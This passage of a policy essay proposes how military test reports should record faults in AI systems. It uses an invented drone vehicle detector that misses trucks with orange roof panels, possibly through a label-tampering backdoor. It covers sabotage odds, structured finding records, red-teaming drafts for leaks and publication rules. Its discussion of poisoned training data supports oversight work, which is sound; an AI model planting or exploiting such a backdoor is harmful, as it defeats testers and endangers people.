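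The causes of faults are seldom known at first, so a report organised by cause would need a chapter for unknown causes. That chapter would soon hold the newest faults, including some of the most dangerous. If the causes were known, this layout would be the most useful one for fixing faults.

Organising the findings by claim follows from the idea of an assurance case, and it suits the narrow claims that Richard and colleagues recommend. It also requires the author to state what each test was for. But a legislator who has never heard of the detector will not want to begin with a list of 15 claims about it.

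### Should deliberate corruption have its own chapter?

Sabotage is worth treating separately because ordinary tests are bad at finding it, investigators need different skills, and the first steps in responding differ. If somebody tampered with a dataset, for example, engineers need to preserve the old data and access logs before they retrain the model, because retraining could destroy the evidence.

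The objection is that nobody knows, on the day of the test, whether the fault they have found is accidental or deliberate. A model might ignore anything with an orange panel because labellers left friendly trucks unmarked in the training footage, or because an enemy agent removed the same labels to create a backdoor. The result would look the same to the crew. Models can also acquire a natural Trojan, a trigger that arises by accident from ordinary data.

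Suppose investigators begin with a 5 percent chance that somebody tampered with the detector. They then find that all the missing labels came from one contractor's account in a single week, a pattern they consider ten times as likely under tampering as by accident. The chance of tampering rises to 34 percent. An accident is still more likely, but a one-in-three chance of sabotage is enough reason to lock the dataset and check the contractor's other work. A report that files each finding under its most likely cause would list this one among the ordinary errors.

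The report should therefore have a chapter on the search for corruption, stating who looked, which version they examined, what access they had, how long they spent and how many planted faults they caught. That chapter would be informative even if the searchers found nothing, and if it were empty, legislators would see that nobody had searched. Any findings of corruption should appear with the system they affect rather than in a separate chapter, each with an estimate of the chance of tampering that investigators can revise.

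### A layout by system and claim

The report is best organised by system, because most of the decisions are about systems. Each entry would open with a short judgement in plain language and then list the tests that did not take place. American law already requires the director of the operational test office to assess each year's waivers of test requirements, and the list would put those waivers in the entries for the systems concerned. The claims about the system would come next, grouped under effectiveness, suitability and survivability so that readers can still compare one year with another. Findings would go under the claims they affect.

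If testers store each finding as a structured record, a computer can also sort them by failure mode, life-cycle stage or cause. A member of Congress could read the entry on the vehicle detector, and an engineer at another agency could look up every detector that fails on a coloured marking. Structured records would also help the Pentagon and other agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases, which GAO found they were not doing.

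The best argument against this layout is that whoever writes the claims decides what counts as a failure. A programme office could claim only that its detector finds 85 percent of vehicles "in standard test footage". If that footage contains no orange panels, the fault doesn't contradict the claim, and a report organised by claim might leave it out. The existing categories are harder to manipulate because, although "effective" is vague, a detector that any enemy can defeat with a sheet of orange plastic is clearly not very effective.

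Two rules would limit the problem. The operational testers, not the programme office, should write the main claims, and faults that fit no claim should appear first in the entry, under their own heading. Some of the problem would remain, because testers depend on the programme's requirements and tend to adopt its wording. This approach also takes work. If each of the 26 evaluations that the operational test office assessed for adequacy in fiscal 2025 had produced 20 findings, the office's reduced staff would have had 520 records to write and keep up to date. A small office should probably start with the faults that could change a decision.

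The programme should also have a right of reply. The law already requires the director to ask the military departments for comments and attach them to the annual report, but the director may publish without any that arrive late. A similar rule for individual findings would let a programme dispute the cause of a fault without delaying the report that the fault exists.

### A record for each finding

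Here is a complete record for the invented fault:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | The detector finds at least 85 percent of military vehicles in its intended use |
| **Version tested** | Model 2.3, compressed for the drone's processor, with the standard camera |
| **Conditions** | Parked trucks on farmland in daylight, filmed from 300 to 1,000 metres at 40 separate sites |
| **Sample and 95 percent interval** | Bare roof: 36 of 40 found (76 to 97 percent). Green sheet: 35 of 40 (73 to 96 percent). Orange panel: 6 of 40 (6 to 30 percent) |
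| **Failure mode** | Misses trucks with an orange panel on the cab roof |
| **Cause and certainty** | Unknown. Missing labels in the training footage are likely. Chance of tampering about 34 percent |
| **Strength of evidence** | Strong for the failure, which a second team reproduced. Weak for the cause |
| **Severity** | High, because an enemy could copy the panel cheaply |
| **Remedy** | Now: crews search by eye as well. Next: preserve the data, correct the labels, retrain and repeat all 120 passes. Agreed but not verified |
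| **Owner** | Programme manager for the retraining, security officer for the inquiry |
| **Expiry date** | 90 days after the test, or sooner if the model, processor or camera changes |

The green sheet is a control. The detector found nearly as many trucks under it as with bare roofs, so the colour or pattern of the orange panel caused the drop in detections, not simply covering the roof.

The report should give a confidence interval even for the good result. The detector found 36 of 40 bare trucks, or 90 percent, which is above the 85 percent requirement, but the interval extends well below that threshold. The record therefore contains strong evidence of one failure and only weak evidence that the detector otherwise performs as claimed.

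An oversight report should record each finding's severity and strength of evidence in separate fields, because people tend to merge them into a single "high", "medium" or "low". A possible backdoor with little evidence behind it and a well-documented fault in the colour of a menu could then both be rated "medium", even though the backdoor needs a quick investigation and the menu fault can wait for the next update.

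Averages can also hide how severe a fault is. With 90 percent recall on bare trucks and 15 percent on trucks with panels, the detector meets the overall requirement as long as fewer than about 7 percent of vehicles carry a panel, which might well be true in peacetime. An enemy who learned of the fault could put a panel on every truck within days.

The owner should be a post with the authority and money to act, since a working group can agree that a fault is serious and then stop meeting, as the responsible-AI council did. Richard and colleagues also recommend assigning an owner to whatever uncertainty testing cannot remove. Once a finding's expiry date passes, the army should stop relying on any claim it supported until someone repeats the test, but should still assume that any fault it revealed is there. Otherwise a programme could dismiss a fault by waiting 90 days instead of fixing it.

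Expiry dates would help readers of audits as well. GAO published its survey answers 14 months after the survey closed, though it updated the project descriptions to March 2026. That delay matters little for a finding about an unfilled post, but a great deal for one about an AI system whose vendor may have replaced the model several times.

### What an army can publish

According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon removed its old test reports from public view in July 2026, arguing that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". The reports are now meant to be available only through a secure site, to people with a military access card.

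The worry is reasonable. One report might mention that a detector struggles with certain markings, a second might name the company that labelled its footage, and a third might list the other systems that company worked on. Each fact alone is of little use to an enemy, but a language model could connect them in seconds. Removing the old reports does little to prevent this, because they had been public for years, any serious adversary could have saved them, and outside groups still host copies. The argument for withholding future reports is stronger, and an official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether those will be public.

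The Pentagon's argument leaves out the drawbacks of secrecy. Congress has used the test reports to decide on funding, as Terrill notes, and public copies let voters see what legislators knew. Secrecy also lets officials hide a failure because it is embarrassing. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, went too far when he called the removal "proof positive" that American weapons are "garbage", since an office might hide good and bad reports alike. But outsiders can no longer easily check how well the weapons work.

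Under American law, if the director sends Congress an annual report that is classified or "controlled unclassified" (not secret, but restricted in circulation), the director must also send an unrestricted version. Congress added the words about controlled information in December 2022, after critics had fought an attempt to put that label on the reports. According to POGO, a separate statute requires the Pentagon to publish on a public website the reports that it must by law submit to Congress.

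For AI findings, a practical rule is to withhold what an enemy could act on and publish the rest. An enemy can easily put orange panels on its trucks, so that weakness should stay secret until the army has corrected every fielded copy of the system. Poor performance in snow is less sensitive because an enemy can't control the weather, though it could time an attack for a snowy day. The report can publish the number of trials, the test date, the owner and the deadline for a remedy, since these are very useful to legislators and of little use to an enemy.

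A public entry for the vehicle detector could read: "In 120 passes, the detector missed most vehicles that had a particular visible feature. The cause is unknown and may include tampering. Crews have interim instructions. The programme manager must correct the fault by 1 March, and the test agency will verify the correction." An enemy would learn that the detector has a weakness, which it probably assumed already, but would still have to identify the feature.

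The classified annex should hold the full record, including the panel, the results for each condition, the methods of any red team, the history of the training data and the evidence about suspects. Its records should carry the same numbers as the public ones, and the public report should state how many findings appear only in the annex. Members of Congress with access could then check whether the public summary is fair, and other readers would at least know how many findings it leaves out.

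Before publication, the army could test the Pentagon's worry by giving a red team the draft, older public reports, a good language model and a week to identify the secret weakness. If the team finds the orange panel, the editors can remove the sentences that led to it and publish the rest. If the team fails, that would be only moderately reassuring, since an enemy has more time and may also have stolen documents.

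A long annex is of little use if overseers have nowhere secure to read it. The 2025 reorganisation of the operational test office also reduced its secure workspaces, and GAO found that this had made it harder for staff to oversee classified work.

Crews with no access to the annex still need the warning about orange panels, or they will trust an empty screen. Once thousands of soldiers know it, some will mention it by phone, and a captured soldier or lost notebook could also reveal it. An army that sends out such a warning should expect it to stay secret for a few weeks and set the repair deadline accordingly.
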